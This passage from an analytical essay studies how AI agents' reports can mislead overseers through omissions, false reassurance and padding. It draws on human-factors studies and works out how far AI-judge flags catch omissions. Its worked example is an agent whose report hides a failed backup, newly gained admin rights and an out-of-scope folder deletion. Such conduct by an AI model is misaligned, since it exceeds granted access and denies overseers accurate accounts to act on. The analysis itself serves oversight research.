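- if the report states that it worked: (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.60) = 1.7%.

An overseer who runs a second backup whenever the risk is above 3% will run one after silence but not after the false reassurance. An overseer who doesn't expect the report to mention backups won't notice the silence, and will do nothing in either case. A fixed form with an entry for each important item makes silence easier to notice. Similarly, a false denial in a confession may prevent an inquiry that a blank entry would have started.

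*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that false reassurance changes decisions. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, in four sessions. They had no AI results in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that they thought came from an AI program but that the researchers had chosen. For four of the cancer cases, the result was wrongly "normal". The radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan in 2.7% of readings of these cases without an AI result, and in 20.7% to 33.0% with the false one.

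The radiologists could check the label against the X-ray throughout, but it still misled them. The analysis covers only five radiologists and four such cases, and the session without AI always came first. That session is also an imperfect example of silence, because the radiologists knew they had no help and had to search for themselves.

When people expect a tool to flag problems, a missing flag may falsely reassure them as much as the word "normal" does. Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier mammogram study by Alberdi and colleagues, in which software marked suspicious areas. For cancers the software missed, readers were right 46% of the time without it and only 21% with it.

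### Reports that the overseer has no time to read

Padding can hide a true warning. Suppose a report contains 40 statements, only one of them a warning, and the overseer has time to read ten. If the warning is equally likely to be anywhere in the report, the overseer will miss it 75% of the time. For that overseer, the report is usually no better than one that omits the warning, even though it has a perfect completeness score. Moving the warning to the top would solve the problem without deleting anything.

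Padding can also weaken a warning that people do read. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, ran six experiments with 3,059 Americans. Some participants got a list of only a drug's serious side effects, while others got a list that also included the most frequent ones, some of them minor, as American rules require. The longer list made people judge the side effects as less severe overall, which made the drug more attractive to them.

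The result makes sense if readers average the items instead of adding them up. Two side effects rated 9 out of 10 for severity have a total of 18 and an average of 9. Adding three more rated 2 raises the total to 24 but lowers the average to 4.8. A report that lists an unauthorized deletion beside several trivial slips could have the same effect on an overseer, although the experiments tested consumers, not professional reviewers.

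The evidence on long professional documents is weaker. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (2021) found that the notes doctors write after appointments grew 60% longer between 2009 and 2018. In 2018, more than half the text in the median note was identical to the patient's previous note in 38 of 46 specialties. Clinicians interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (2025) thought that people review longer notes less carefully and so miss errors. *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2019), a review, links bloated records to delayed or incorrect decisions. These sources make the problem plausible but don't measure how many more errors a reviewer misses as a note gets longer.

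*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (2026) found no correlation between the length of intensive-care notes and the number of omissions or false statements in them. This suggests that longer notes are not necessarily worse written, but the study didn't test whether readers miss more in them. No controlled experiment seems to have varied the length of an AI agent's report and measured what its overseer overlooks.

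### What a flag is worth when omissions are rare

An overseer who is short of time might read only the reports that an AI judge flags. Whether this works depends on how common serious omissions are. If *p* is the share of reports that hide one, *d* the share of these that the judge flags, and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports have a serious omission and the other 950 are sound. The table applies the rates Fox and colleagues measured for their best coarse judge, the single prompt that lists facts before checking them, and the pipeline that checks each fact separately.

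| Method | Detection and false-alarm rates (%) | Omissions caught | False alarms | Correct flags (%) | Unflagged reports with an omission (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse judge | 8.3 and 6.5 | 4 | 62 | 6 | 4.9 |
| Single prompt | 36.9 and 6.2 | 18 | 59 | 24 | 3.4 |
| Pipeline | 24.6 and 2.7 | 12 | 26 | 32 | 3.9 |

The coarse judge is almost useless for catching omissions. It flags 66 reports and catches four omissions, whereas picking 66 reports at random would catch about three. A report that it passes still has a 4.9% chance of containing an omission, compared with 5% before the check, so its approval gives an overseer almost no evidence that the report is complete.

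The other two methods do much better, but they still miss 32 and 38 of the 50 omissions. These figures are based on detection rates for planted omissions of every grade. At the detection rates for critical omissions alone, the single prompt would catch 29 and the pipeline 20, with the same number of false alarms.

The time it takes to check each flag also matters. A flag from the single prompt requires an overseer to compare the whole report with its log, while the pipeline names the fact to check. If comparing a report takes ten minutes and checking a named fact takes one, the single prompt's 77 flags would take about 13 hours and the pipeline's 38 would take less than 40 minutes. An overseer with a free day should probably use the single prompt and catch six more omissions, while one with an hour should use the pipeline.

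The results also change with *p*. If 200 of the 1,000 reports had an omission, 69% of the pipeline's flags would be correct, compared with 8% if only ten had one.

All these rates come from constructed clinical notes and may not transfer to agents' reports. At the rates from the notes by commercial AI scribes, the coarse judge would catch 15 of the 50 omissions and raise 93 false alarms, the pipeline would catch 26 and raise 213, and the single prompt would catch 43 and raise 420. With a new cutoff, the single prompt would catch 16 and raise 49. These totals may be too pessimistic, since some of the false alarms were probably real omissions. An overseer would still need a sample of reports from their own system, with known omissions, before choosing a cutoff.

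### When each failure ranks first

Omission does the most harm when the overseer can check claims against a log but has no list of what the report should contain. False statements about actions are then easy to find, so most of the errors left after checking will be omissions. Omission also does the most harm with the kind of monitor Singhvi assumes, which reacts only to explicit mentions. Training that discourages a model from mentioning its shortcuts would make this worse.

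A false statement is the most harmful failure when the overseer has to act on the report alone and would drop a precaution because of it. It is also the most harmful when it describes an outcome that the overseer can't confirm from the log. If the report has a fixed list of required items, false statements become more harmful relative to other failures, because the overseer can see a blank entry but may believe a false one.

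Padding is the most harmful failure when the report is accurate and includes the warning, but surrounds it with so much other material that the overseer is likely to miss it or take it less seriously. Padding matters less if a program reads the whole report and extracts the warnings, or if the agent has to put them at the top.

The same report can therefore call for different priorities. In the server report from the first section, the agent gave the wrong finishing time and left out a failed backup, its new administrator rights and the deletion of a folder outside its task. An overseer with the log can correct the time in seconds and should spend the remaining time looking for what the report left out. An overseer without the log is also harmed most by the omissions, because the wrong finishing time is unlikely to change any decision. Falsely reporting that the backup succeeded could have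 done more harm than not mentioning it.
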